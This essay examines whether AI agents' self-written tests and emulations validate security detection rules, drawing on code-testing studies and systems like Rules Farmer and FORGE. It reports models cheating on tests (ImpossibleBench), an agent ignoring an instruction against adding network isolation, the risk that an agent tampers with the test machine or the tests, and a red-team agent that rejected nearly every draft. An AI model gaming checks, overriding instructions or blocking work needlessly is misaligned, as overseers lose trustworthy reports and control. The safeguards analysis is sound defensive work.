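Amazon's internal system, Autonomous Threat Analysis, became public in November 2025 through reports by SiliconANGLE (2025) and other outlets. As Amazon describes it, attack agents choose commands and run them on isolated test systems, while separate defence agents query the resulting logs and write or improve rules. Timestamped logs from the test machines show that each attack ran. When an attack fails to execute, the agents analyse the error and try again, usually succeeding within three attempts. This is a legitimate reason to change an emulation, because the attack itself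 had failed.

One case study covered Python reverse shells, which make a compromised computer connect to the attacker and accept commands. The attack agents got 37 variations to work. In a later round, the system generated 64 variants and developed an improved rule. On those variants and one hour of production audit data, the rule had a precision and recall of 1.00. A human approves each change before it goes live.

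Separating attackers from defenders prevents the rule's author from choosing only attacks that suit the rule. But Amazon doesn't mention holding out any variants while the system improved the rule, so the perfect recall may partly reflect overfitting. The hour of production data is also short. If a rule raises one false alert a day at a random time, an hour's sample will miss it about 96 percent of the time.

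ARMS, Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues' system, uses a similarity search to choose the attack. It takes an existing Sigma rule and identifies related ATT&CK techniques that could serve the same purpose. For each technique, it collects the Atomic Red Team tests and selects the one whose description most resembles the original rule. A language model then writes a new rule from that test's command.

The researchers tested the new rules with Caldera, MITRE's tool for automating attacks. Depending on the language model, between 49 and 55 rules applied to their test machine, and at least 94.1 percent of these detected the attack. ChatGPT without ARMS produced only 15 applicable rules, of which 13 worked. The paper does not list the attacks that Caldera ran. If they were the same commands from which the model had written the rules, the 94.1 percent measures how well a model turns a known command into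 a working rule. That figure would not estimate recall when an attacker does the same thing another way.

### Safeguards on self-run emulation

The team can set the list of attack variants before the agent writes the rule. Magonia recommends this order, which comes from test-driven development, where programmers write tests before code. For scheduled tasks, the list might contain schtasks.exe, PowerShell, WMI and a direct call to the Windows programming library. The example rule detects one of these four. The agent cannot leave out the other three without the team noticing, and the team can either accept the rule's scope or ask for more rules.

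Maiorano shows how to make it hard to change such a list without anyone noticing. Every attack has a permanent identifier, and a published hash of the whole file reveals any later change. Anyone who modifies an attack must give it a new identifier, and the old one stays on record.

A fixed list of attacks helps less if the agent draws it up from a threat report that it has misread. Ready-made attacks depend less on the agent's reading. In *Agentic AI Security*, Ballmer (2026) describes a pipeline by David Burkett of Corelight Labs in which one agent writes the rule and LimaCharlie's Atomic Red Team extension triggers the activity that tests it. The agent does not design these attacks, although somebody still has to select which ones to run. Emulation does not address false positives, but another agent in the pipeline watches the number of alerts and can switch off a rule that produces too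 many. A team could extend the list with attack agents that try to evade the rule.

Keeping failed runs prevents the agent from reporting only its successes. For every run, the record should show whether the attack worked, whether the log recorded it and whether the rule fired. Opel (2025), in *Building Scalable Detection-as-Code Pipelines with Agentic Validation and Refinement*, proposes a pipeline that counts missed attacks as well as detections. At the highest level of the maturity framework described in *Detection Testing & Validation*, failed validations automatically become new evaluations, so later versions of a rule are tested against attacks that earlier versions missed.

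The agent that writes the rule should also have no write access to the emulation. In Botelho's exercise, Claude built the test machine, installed the sensor and ran the malware. An agent with that access could make a rule fire by changing the machine, for instance by turning on command-line logging that the company's computers lack. It would be safer for a separate account to own the attack scripts, the logging settings and the record of runs. The agent writing the rule could then request a run and read the result, but change only the rule.

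Instructions in a prompt are a poor substitute for such permissions. In *Analyzing real malware with Claude Code and LimaCharlie*, Ballmer (2026) describes a workshop where Botelho told Claude not to include network isolation in a rule. Claude still included the action, which cuts a computer off from the network. The rule would have passed a test that checks only for an alert.

With restricted write access, the agent that writes the rule can still read the results and fit the rule to them, so the team also needs to withhold some recordings from the agent.

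## What studies of AI-written code and unit tests show

The examples so far show how a faulty rule can pass a test written by the same agent, but not how often this happens. Software researchers have measured the same problem in ordinary code. Most study unit tests, which run a small piece of a program on a chosen input and compare the output with an expected result. In this invented example, the task was to return the largest number in a list, or `None` if the list is empty.

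```
def largest(numbers):
    if not numbers:
        return 0
    return max(numbers)

assert largest([3, 8, 5]) == 8
assert largest([]) == 0
```

The last two lines are the tests. The function wrongly returns 0 for an empty list, and the second test expects 0, so both tests pass. A model that reads the function before writing the tests can easily make this mistake, because it can take the expected results from the function instead of from the task.

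### Tests written after faulty code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, compared the tests that language models wrote when they were shown a faulty program and when they were not. They used five models and three public collections of Python tasks. HumanEval+ and MBPP consist of short exercises, while BigCodeBench has harder tasks that draw on 139 software libraries.

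Each model wrote ten solutions to every task. The researchers ran them against the collection's reference tests and kept only programs that gave wrong answers. They dropped programs that crashed or failed more than half of the reference tests, since those faults are easy to find. If several faulty programs remained for a task, the researchers kept the one that failed the fewest tests.

The models then wrote unit tests from the task description, from the faulty program, or from both, each time in a fresh session. They could repair tests that did not compile, but they could not change an expected result because a test had failed. A set of tests counted as detecting the fault if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one, so a test that failed because its expected result was wrong did not count.

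Another experiment imitated an ordinary session with a coding assistant, in which the model writes a program and the user then asks for tests. The researchers inserted the faulty program into the conversation as the model's own reply, so that every method faced the same faults. Tests written in this conversation detected about 14 percent of the faults, compared with about 25 percent for tests written in a fresh session from the description alone.

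The table shows how many percentage points higher fault detection was with the description alone.

| Model | Compared with description and program | Compared with the same conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.7 | 7.9 |

Konstantinou and colleagues write these gaps with percent signs and at one point describe the result as 11.7 percent more faults, but they must mean percentage points. A rise from 14 to 25 percent is 11 points, close to their figure, whereas the relative increase is almost 80 percent. The gaps in the right-hand column average 12.7, so the stated average may contain an error, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

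Tests that models wrote from both the program and its description detected only 1.9 points more than tests written from the program alone, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. If detection rules behave the same way, an agent gains little from keeping the threat report open while it tests a finished rule.

### What did not explain the gap

The researchers tried three prompts meant to make a model think harder. The first asked it to summarise the program before writing tests. The second, chain-of-thought, asked it to reason about the expected behaviour first. The third, chain-of-verification, had it draft tests and then answer questions designed to reveal mistakes in them. The model was shown the program in all three cases, and fault detection was on average 13 to 16 points lower than when it was given only the description.

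The number of tests does not explain the gap either. With chain-of-verification, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests but detected fewer faults than with the 4,374 it wrote from the description alone. Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests, does not explain the gap either. It averaged at least 95 percent for every model, whether the tests were written from the description alone or in the same conversation. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), a replication study, likewise found that coverage measured on buggy code does not necessarily show whether the tests will find the bug.

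The best clue comes from tests that trigger a fault without detecting it, which happens when the program produces a wrong answer but the test's expected result is wrong too. Tests written from the description alone detected the most faults, even though they often triggered the fewest. This suggests that the other tests triggered faults but had the wrong expected results. Konstantinou and colleagues also suspect the expected results, but they did not grade them directly.

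Tests written from the task description alone kept their advantage even when the description was vague. On MBPP, the researchers replaced the descriptions with three weaker versions. Tests written from these alone still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written from both the original description and the program.

Even the better method missed three in four faults, partly because the selection favoured faults that are hard to find. Another likely reason is that a model that misread a description while writing the program can misread it again while writing the tests, even in a fresh session. The models were also mostly small and cheap, so the 14 and 25 percent figures are not estimates for the strongest current agents.

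### Who supplies the expected result

*Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) separated choosing test inputs from working out the expected outputs, using 200 problems from AtCoder, a programming-contest site that judges solutions with official test cases. In one version of the experiment, a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs for testing its own solution. In the other, the model wrote only the inputs, and a correct solution calculated the outputs.

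Solutions passed the models' own test cases more often than the official ones. The pass rate was up to 40 percent higher when the model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, but only up to 5 percent higher when it wrote just the inputs. On some of the hardest problems, a model produced no correct solutions, yet some of its solutions passed its own tests.

Both figures are maximums, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of the expected outputs. Still, the contrast is consistent with Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, which suggested that wrong expected outputs cause much of the problem. The small excess in the second version also shows that a model can test too few difficult inputs even when every expected output is right.

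The models' own test cases did expose errors in some solutions, and Zhang and colleagues consider self-testing a workable way for a model to improve its solutions. They also found that a model wrote better test cases after reading a correct human solution, especially for hard problems. An agent testing its own detection rule cannot count on that benefit, because it does not yet know whether the rule is correct.

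### Bugs from real Java projects

The effect may be larger or smaller in real software than in contest problems and short exercises. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, used 318 methods (named blocks of code) from open-source Java projects, each in two versions, one with a real bug and one after developers fixed it. Eleven models wrote tests from one version or the other, and the researchers ran every test on both.

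One Java method should report that two pieces of text are equal if they contain the same characters, even if they are stored as different types of object. The buggy version reported that they were different, and a model that read it wrote a test requiring that wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues call a test misguided if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the fixed one, which is the opposite of what an effective test does.

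| What the model read | Misguided tests | Effective tests |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy version | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Fixed version | 0.46% | 8.51% |

These are shares of individual tests, most of which check behaviour that the bug does not affect. When a model was shown the buggy version, it was more likely to write a test that expected the buggy behaviour than one that failed because of it.

Models that wrote a larger share of effective tests from fixed code also tended to write a larger share of misguided tests from buggy code, with a correlation of 0.72, plausibly because a model that follows code closely also follows its mistakes. The models date from 2025, and the correlation does not show what newer models will do, but it gives no reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

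Zhao and colleagues then tried to remove the bug's influence by having a model read the buggy code and describe what the method was meant to do. The test-writing prompt contained this description instead of the code. The next table gives the average number of methods, out of 318, in which at least one test found the bug.

| What the model had while writing tests | Methods in which a test found the bug |
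|---|---|
| Buggy code | 45 (14%) |
| Buggy code and the description | 52 (16%) |
| Neither | 55 (17%) |
| The description | 73 (23%) |
| A description written after looking for likely mistakes | 87 (27%) |

The models did slightly better when given neither the code nor a description than when given the code. Asking them to look for mistakes while still showing them the code raised the number only to 54, so hiding the code and supplying a description helped more.

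The rise from 14 percent to between 23 and 27 percent is close to the rise from 14 to 25 percent in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment. The match is partly luck, because the languages, bugs and selection methods differ. But two groups found that leaving faulty code out of the test-writing prompt substantially increased fault detection.

A description can also contain the bug. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 318 descriptions after looking for likely mistakes, and people who checked them found that 48 still contained the bug. Tests based on those 48 found the bug in only six cases and included a misguided test in 24. The same risk applies to Google's Detection Engineering Agent when it builds both events and rules from one structured description of a threat report.

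When models worked from buggy code, repeated revision added more misguided tests than effective ones. The researchers returned error messages to the models and let them revise their tests for three rounds. With the buggy code, the average number of misguided tests per model rose by about 32 and the number of effective tests by about 18. With the description, misguided tests rose by about 18 and effective tests by about 36.

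### Newer agents with a detailed specification

Missing information could explain some of these failures. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents detailed written specifications for 165 command-line programs and asked for a complete set of tests for each, without showing them the programs. The researchers had planted an average of 74 faults per program, each breaking one requirement in the specification.

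On average, 88 percent of the agents' tests passed on the correct program, so most expected results were right. But the best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, caught only 55.5 percent of the planted faults. GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1 percent, and the other four models caught less than 40 percent. The top two models were better at writing the software than at testing it, and programs they wrote from the specifications passed more than 90 percent of the reference tests.

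Many tests covered a program's main function but left out unusual inputs and combinations. Others ran the faulty code but checked too little to detect the fault. For example, one program could generate scripts for several command shells, and a planted fault made it produce a Zsh script when the user requested one for Elvish. Claude Opus 5's test requested an Elvish script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned certain commands, so the Zsh script passed.

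Access to the correct program did little to help GPT-5.6 Sol's tests catch faults. The agent could run the program to look up the right outputs, which raised the share of valid tests from 94.4 to 98.4 percent, but the share of faults caught rose only from 37.7 to 38.1 percent. The agent still did not test enough of the inputs that would expose faults.

When the researchers replaced the specifications for 30 programs with the developers' own documentation, the share of faults that GPT-5.6 Sol caught fell from 25.5 to 4.0 percent. Some of that drop is to be expected, because an agent cannot test a requirement that is missing from the material it is given.

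These rates probably overstate how well self-written tests catch an agent's own mistakes. The researchers' tools introduced the faults, so an agent had no particular reason to repeat them in its tests, as it might if they came from its own misunderstanding of the specification.

### Whether agents benefit from their own tests

A test that is poor evidence for a reviewer could still help an agent while it works. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A problem counts as solved if the agent's code passes the benchmark's own tests.

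Models differed widely in how often they wrote tests. GPT-5.2 created new test files for 2.4 percent of the problems and solved 71.8 percent. Kimi K2 Thinking created them for 97.6 percent and solved 63.4 percent. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of testing because the models differ in many other ways, so Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions for four models.

| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after |
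|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write test files | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write test files | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the results do not rule out a benefit from writing tests. Both models told to stop writing tests solved fewer problems. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2.

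DeepSeek's results are a stronger hint that testing helps. On 373 problems, it wrote test files under the original instructions but none under the new ones, and it solved 21 fewer of these problems under the new instructions. This comparison is less reliable than the overall result because the model's own behaviour determined which problems were included.

The agents also used their test files for more than testing. For every model that wrote enough test files to analyse, print statements outnumbered checks. Claude Opus 4.5's files contained about 20 print statements and five checks per solved problem. Printing a value can help an agent understand a program, but it doesn't test whether the value is correct. Similarly, querying a SIEM to see which fields an event contains may help an agent write a better rule, but it doesn't test the rule.

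Writing tests also increases token use. Without new test files, Kimi K2 Thinking used 49 percent fewer input tokens per problem, and DeepSeek used 33 percent fewer. A team might accept the extra token use for a small improvement in its agent's rules, but it still could not treat the agent's passing tests as independent evidence that the rules work.

### What a pass is worth

The earlier example, in which 30 percent of the rules were wrong, follows a general formula. Let *w* be the share of an agent's rules that are wrong, and *c* the share of wrong rules that fail the test. Assume for now that correct rules always pass.

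Of all the rules, a share *w*(1 − *c*) are wrong and pass anyway. A share 1 − *w* are correct and pass. Dividing the wrong rules that pass by all the rules that pass gives:

`share wrong among passing rules = w(1 − c) / (w(1 − c) + 1 − w) = w(1 − c) / (1 − wc)`

For 100 rules of which 30 are wrong, the results are:

| Wrong rules that the test catches | Wrong rules that pass | All rules that pass | Share wrong among passing rules |
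|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 100 | 30.0% |
| 14% | 25.8 | 95.8 | 26.9% |
| 25% | 22.5 | 92.5 | 24.3% |
| 55.5% | 13.4 | 83.4 | 16.0% |
| 80% | 6 | 76 | 7.9% |

The 14 and 25 percent rates come from Konstantinou and colleagues' Python programs, and the 55.5 percent rate comes from the planted faults in TestSuiteBench. None of these rates was measured on detection rules. The 80 percent rate and the assumed 30 percent share of wrong rules are illustrative.

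If a test catches 14 percent of wrong rules, passing it lowers the chance that a rule is wrong by only about three percentage points. To cut the share of wrong rules among those that pass to 5 percent, the test would have to catch about 88 percent of all wrong rules.

The agent's reliability in writing rules matters as much as the test. If only 10 percent of the rules are wrong, a test that catches 25 percent of those leaves 7.7 percent wrong among the rules that pass. That is slightly better than the 7.9 percent in the last row, where a much stronger test checks rules from a less reliable agent. A team that sees few failures in production therefore cannot conclude that its tests are good, because the agent may write good rules.

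Real tests also fail correct work. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, about 16 percent of the tests failed on both the buggy and the fixed version. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, a survey of the field, recommend measuring both kinds of result: how many faulty programs the tests reject, and how many correct ones. If *f* is the share of correct rules that fail, the formula becomes:

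`share wrong among passing rules = w(1 − c) / (w(1 − c) + (1 − w)(1 − f))`

A pass is evidence that a rule is correct only if the test fails wrong rules more often than correct ones, however many rules it fails overall. Suppose 30 percent of the rules are wrong, and the test fails 25 percent of the wrong rules and 25 percent of the correct ones. Then 30 percent of the rules that pass are wrong, the same share as before testing.

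A team could estimate both rates for its own agent using one set of rules that experts have confirmed and another with known faults, preferably faults the agent itself made. The agent would write tests for both sets under its normal working conditions, and the team would count the failures in each set. Rules with planted faults would be easier to collect, but like the planted faults in TestSuiteBench, they might make the agent's tests look better than they are.

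### Why more tests may not help

A test that catches 25 percent of wrong rules misses 75 percent. Five such tests together miss 0.75⁵, or 23.7 percent, if they are independent, meaning that passing one test makes a wrong rule no more likely to pass another.

Now suppose that 60 percent of the wrong rules rest on an assumption that all five tests share. None of the tests can catch those rules. If each test catches 62.5 percent of the remaining wrong rules, its overall catch rate is still 0.4 × 0.625, or 25 percent. Someone who measured only one test at a time would see no difference from the independent tests. Together, though, the five miss:

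`0.6 + 0.4 × 0.375⁵ = 0.603`

| | Wrong rules missed | Share wrong among passing rules |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 75.0% | 24.3% |
| Five independent tests | 23.7% | 9.2% |
| Five tests with the shared assumption | 60.3% | 20.5% |

The right-hand column again assumes that 30 percent of all rules are wrong and that correct rules pass. A hundred more tests with the same shared assumption would still miss 60 percent of the wrong rules.

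For the example rule, an agent could write five synthetic events with different task names, folders, schedules, users and programs to run. They would look varied to a reviewer, but all five would pass if they shared the rule's wrong field name.

The 60 percent figure is invented, and the studies contain no real figure for rules. They do show that the effect of adding tests varies widely. In TestSuiteBench, larger sets of tests generally caught more faults. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about a fifth as many tests as the reference sets contained and caught far fewer faults than Claude Opus 5, whose sets were almost as large as the reference. But the combined tests of three models still missed 41 percent of the planted faults. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, nearly doubling the number of tests did not make up for letting the model see the faulty program.

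The difference probably arises because the tests miss faults for different reasons. A large application has hundreds of requirements, and a small set of tests leaves many of them unchecked, so further tests can fill those gaps. A short function has few requirements, and the tests already run almost all of its lines. The problem is then more likely to be a wrong expected result, which adding more tests with the same wrong result does not correct.

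Detection rules can have both problems. Adding tests helps if the new ones use PowerShell or WMI, but not if they all rely on the same false assumption about the logs.

More tests can also cause more false failures. If each of five tests independently fails 5 percent of correct rules, 22.6 percent of correct rules will fail at least one test. An agent that edits those rules until they pass may break some of them.

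### How detection rules differ from code

A coding task usually comes with a description of what the program should do, and often with examples. In TestSuiteBench, the median specification was more than 5,000 words long. A threat report describes what one attacker did, usually without listing other ways to achieve the same result or the field names in the reader's SIEM. Weak descriptions did little harm with the short MBPP exercises, perhaps because a model can guess what such an exercise requires. A model writing detection rules cannot guess how a particular company has configured its logging, so the fall from 25.5 to 4.0 percent with ordinary developer documentation may better indicate the risk for detection engineering.

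Detection rules also face an adversary. Most users of a program do not look for inputs that make it fail, so a fault that affects one input in ten may cause trouble only occasionally. But an attacker who suspects that a company watches schtasks.exe has a reason to use something else. A rule that detects nine out of ten variants in a test could have recall close to zero against an attacker who knows to choose the tenth.

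A detection rule must also stay silent on benign data. Suppose a company records ten million events a day and a rule wrongly matches one in 100,000. Analysts would receive 100 false alerts a day, but a test with 50 randomly chosen harmless events would have only about a 0.05 percent chance of including one that triggers the rule. A handful of examples can be enough to test a simple function, but it can't establish that a rule raises few enough false alerts to be usable.

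These differences suggest that self-written tests may work even less well for detection rules than for code, but detection rules have one advantage. Running a program shows what it does but not what it should do, so the expected result has to come from a description, a person or another program. Running an attack gives the agent evidence from outside its own reasoning. If the attack succeeded and the relevant log recorded it, a rule meant to detect it should raise an alert.

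An emulation therefore resembles the version of Zhang and colleagues' experiment in which the model chose the inputs and a correct solution supplied the outputs. In that version, the pass rate on the model's own cases exceeded the official rate by at most 5 percent instead of 40. This is a reason to expect more from emulation than from synthetic events, although the AtCoder figures do not show how much more.

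Using the correct program corrected many of GPT-5.6 Sol's expected results but hardly increased the number of faults its tests caught, because the agent still chose what to try. Testing a detection rule by emulation is limited in the same way if the agent runs only schtasks.exe.

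## Giving the tests to a different agent

If an agent writes a rule that covers only schtasks.exe, a second agent might test it with PowerShell and expose the gap. The chance of this depends on what the two agents still have in common.

### What each kind of separation removes

| Separation | Error it can expose | Error it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| The tester works in a fresh context | A wrong conclusion that the author reached early in its session | Mistakes the tester copies from the rule, if it can read the rule |
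| The tester writes the tests before the rule exists | Expected results copied from the rule | A misreading of the report that both make |
| The tester works from a different source text | An omission in the author's threat report | A false belief of the model, for example about a field name |
| The tester runs on a different model | A false belief peculiar to one model | False beliefs that most models have |
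| Neither agent can edit the other's work | A pass obtained by weakening the test | Any mistake that both make separately |

A fresh context on its own may do little to improve a review. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, including code and technical documents, and scored language-model reviews by F1. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6 percent, not significantly better than the 27.1 percent for a single review in the original session. A second review in the original session scored 21.7 percent.

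Song's fresh reviewer still read the finished work. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, a fresh session raised fault detection from about 14 to 25 percent, but only when the faulty program was left out. So keeping the rule out of the session seems to matter more than starting a new session.

An agent that writes the tests before the rule exists can't copy the rule. This doesn't help if both agents start from the same mistake, as can happen when Google's Detection Engineering Agent derives events and rules from one structured description.

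Instead of the original report, the tester could work from another company's report on the same malware, or from the malware itself. Rewording the original report is not enough. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, argue that models tend to repeat the same error when given a paraphrased task. Their method changes the task so that it needs a different algorithm. For example, one program computes an output from an input, and another recovers the input from the output. If the second program recovers the first one's input, both are more likely to be correct. The method raised the probability of choosing a correct program by 16 percent over methods such as generated tests.

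Detection engineering splits naturally into two tasks. The author writes a pattern that searches for an attack's traces, and the tester writes the commands that leave them. PowerShell commands don't use the log's field names, so the tester can't repeat a wrong field name from the pattern, and running the commands with real logging exposes the error. Both the pattern and the commands can still contain the same misreading of which program the attacker used.

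Having a different model write the tests helps in part. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. They combined three or five programs by majority vote and compared the improvement with the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Combinations of programs from different models achieved 43 and 44 percent of that gain, while combinations from a single model achieved less than 30 percent. Programs that fail together limit testing as well as voting, although a test needs only one disagreement to reveal a fault.

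An agent that can edit the tests for its own rule can pass by changing them. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models coding tasks that nobody could complete without cheating. Frontier models frequently cheated, and stronger models generally did so more often. The agent that writes the rule should therefore not be able to edit the tests. The tester should not be able to edit the rule either, because it would then be testing its own work.

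### Reading the rule in order to evade it

A tester that never sees the rule tries the attacks it expects, regardless of what the rule covers. If it lists ten ways to create a scheduled task and the rule detects six, the rule's estimated recall is 60 percent on that selection of attacks.

A tester that reads the rule can look for its weak points. It can tell from the example rule that a renamed copy of schtasks.exe will not meet the first condition, which a tester without the rule might try only by luck. The share of these attacks that the rule detects measures how hard the rule is to evade, but only for an attacker as capable as the tester. It does not estimate recall, because the tester chose the attacks to escape detection. Twenty failed attempts to evade a rule are good evidence for it only if the tester is a skilled attacker.

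Reading the rule can also narrow the tester's search. A tester that concentrates on the rule's conditions may miss that the attack could leave its traces in a different log.

### Rules Farmer

Rules Farmer has an attack agent that reads the rule. Ciocca, Ferreira and colleagues, in *Toward Agentic Intrusion Detection in the Internet of Things*, presented it at SBSeg 2026, a Brazilian security conference. It writes rules for Snort 3, a program that searches network traffic, to detect attacks on XRCE-DDS, a protocol that connects small devices in robots and drones to larger computers. The loop works as follows:

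1. A user describes an attack in plain language, and the defence agent writes a Snort rule and checks its syntax.
2. The system sends three kinds of legitimate message across the test network and rejects the rule if it fires on any of them.
3. The system runs the basic attack against a test machine to see whether the rule detects it.
4. The attack agent reads the whole rule and rewrites the attack program to evade it.
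5. If the rule detects this variant, the attack agent tries another. If not, the defence agent writes a new rule.

A campaign succeeds when one rule detects 20 variants in a row within 50 executions. Both agents ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

All four campaigns succeeded. The last column below is calculated from the published detection rates and leaves out the final 20 detections of each campaign.

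| Attack | Executions | Variants | Rules | Detected before the final 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of packets | 41 | 40 | 17 | 5 of 21 |
| Malformed messages | 42 | 37 | 15 | 8 of 22 |
| Session hijacking | 41 | 33 | 17 | 5 of 21 |
| Abuse of fragmented messages | 43 | 32 | 23 | 0 of 23 |
| Total | 167 | 142 | 72 | 18 of 87 |

Three of the four first rules had valid syntax but missed even the basic attack. The first rule for fragmented messages searched for four bytes that spell RTPS, the name of the protocol that full-sized DDS systems use. XRCE-DDS messages have a different header, which may well explain the miss. A test that restated the rule's four bytes would have passed. Four rules are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the misses show that a rule can pass a syntax check and still fail to detect an attack.

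### What twenty detections in a row establish

Ciocca and colleagues derive a bound from the stopping rule. Let *p* be the probability that a new variant evades the rule. If variants are independent, the probability of 20 consecutive detections is (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting this to 5 percent gives:

`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139`

A rule that more than 13.9 percent of variants could evade would detect the variant in all 20 rounds less than 5 percent of the time, so 20 detections out of 20 put the evasion rate below 13.9 percent with 95 percent confidence. Thirty detections in a row would lower the bound to 9.5 percent, and getting it below 5 percent would take about 59.

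The bound covers only the kinds of variant that the attack agent produces, and it assumes the variants are independent. Ciocca and colleagues acknowledge both limits, noting that the agent writes its variants one after another against the same rule. If 20 variants amounted to only five independent attempts, the bound would be 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45 percent.

Their record suggests that the agent made a narrow range of changes. For every attack, it changed the payload size in at least 86 percent of variants and the timing in at least 67 percent, but the source port in at most 19 percent. Some narrowness is expected from an agent that targets the features the rule uses.

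The final rule for the packet flood fires when one sender exceeds five packets in ten seconds with payloads between 1,100 and 1,300 bytes. An attacker who had read the rule could evade it by sending only 1,000-byte packets. The attack agent could see the rule and changed the payload size in almost every variant, yet none of the last 20 escaped detection. Perhaps each variant sent packets of many sizes, so that some always fell within the range. This would also explain how the first rule, which looked for payloads under 30 bytes, detected the basic attack. If so, the 20 results all depended on one property of the attack program and were far from independent.

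Using the same model for the rules and the tests is another reason for doubt, because an evasion the model doesn't generate will be missing from both the rule and the variants. Rules Farmer can run each agent on a different model, but Ciocca and colleagues leave the comparison between shared and separate models to future work. A team could make that comparison by freezing the four final rules and giving them to an attack agent that runs on another model.

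Even with independent variants, the bound doesn't account for how the system selects the final rule. The system keeps replacing rules until one survives 20 rounds, so mediocre rules get several chances to pass by luck. Suppose each rule in a campaign misses 13.9 percent of variants. The chance of 20 detections in a row within 50 attempts would be about 25 percent. Testing the frozen final rule on another 20 variants would bring the chance of a perfect run back to 5 percent.

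Some variants may not have been working attacks. The system checked that each modified program could be built and recorded how it exited, but did not check whether it did any harm. Eleven of the 142 variants timed out. Ciocca and colleagues say they excluded these from the evasions, but their detection and evasion rates add up to 100 percent of executions, so it is unclear how they counted the timeouts.

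### Benign traffic below the alert threshold

In the fragmented-message campaign, the rules detected none of the first 23 executions and then all of the next 20. The last rule was either much better than the earlier ones or much broader. Three of the four final rules no longer inspect packet contents and instead match a range of sizes and a rate. Ciocca and colleagues accept that such rules may match more legitimate traffic.

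The benign check was supposed to prevent this. It sends a keepalive ping, a larger registration message and a heartbeat, all at a rate below the rules' thresholds. But 71 of the 72 rules contain a rate filter, which suppresses the alert until enough matching packets have arrived within a set time. Such a rule could match every benign packet and still raise no alert. The check can catch a rule without a rate filter if it matches benign traffic, but passing the check is only weak evidence that the other 71 don't.

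The final rule for malformed messages shows the risk. It looks for a single byte with the value 04 and fires when one sender exceeds 20 such packets in 30 seconds. Suppose a sensor sends ten messages a second, each with 100 random bytes. About a third would contain that byte by chance, or roughly 97 in 30 seconds, which is enough to trigger the alert. Real payloads are not random, so the true share could be higher or lower, but a test with slow traffic cannot reveal the problem. Replaying benign traffic at the highest rate the devices normally reach would be a better test.

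Ciocca and colleagues do not present the check as a measurement of false positives. They also did not save its results, so nobody can tell how many rules it rejected.

### Mitiga's FORGE

A company that has its customers' logs can test rules for false positives on real activity. *Automated Detection Engineering* (2026), from the cloud-security company Mitiga, describes FORGE, the system Mitiga uses to write its own detection rules. This is the vendor's own account, and it gives no rates of faulty rules or missed attacks.

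Many agents draft rules in parallel, each for one technique and one type of log. Two reviewers, the first on a larger model and the second on a faster one, check each draft against Mitiga's written standards. A red-team agent looks for weaknesses by listing harmless activities that could set the rule off. FORGE then runs the surviving rules on data from several customers, and a human reviews the rules that remain.

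Mitiga's first red-team agent rejected almost every draft that reached it because, the company explains, nearly every useful rule has some false positives and some way around it. Mitiga rebuilt the agent to estimate the size of the risk, suggest a tighter condition, and reject only hopeless drafts. The company attributes its biggest improvement in quality to having agents repair rejected drafts instead of discarding them.

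Some drafts passed review but failed to load, so Mitiga added an automatic loading check before the run on customer data. That run is the most independent part of FORGE, because no agent chose the field names or the ordinary activity in the data. It can show that a rule uses a field that does not exist or fires thousands of times a day.

Firing on customer data is weaker evidence that a rule detects attacks. Mitiga wants rules to fire on this data, but within set noise limits. If nobody knows of an attack in the data, an alert may well be a false positive. A sound rule for an attack that no customer has suffered should not fire, so requiring it to fire would count against it. Mitiga recognises this problem and plans to run each attack in a controlled environment before releasing the rule for it. The company reports releasing more than 1,000 rules over several months, but that count doesn't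 measure their accuracy.

### Judges that only read the rule

In some pipelines the second agent reviews the rule without running anything. Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues (2026), in *From Threat Intelligence to Detection*, describe AutoSigma, which turns threat reports into Sigma rules. One language model drafts a rule and another scores it, though the same model can do both. If the score is below 8 out of 10, the draft goes back with comments, for up to five rounds.

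The judge has to decide from the text alone whether the rule would detect the described attack, whether its field names and logic make sense, and whether its format is correct. The rule and the report might both mention schtasks.exe, but the judge can't tell from them that the command line field is empty in the company's logs.

Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues counted a rule as valid if a converter could translate it into a SIEM query. On five reports about the hacking group APT41, adding the judge raised the share of valid rules from 87 to 100 percent with GPT-4o-mini and from 50 to 76 percent with a small local model. The converter would have found the same errors without a second model, so this gain is not evidence that the judge can assess detection logic. The study's other measures compare the rules with the reports or with reference rules, and none involves running an attack.

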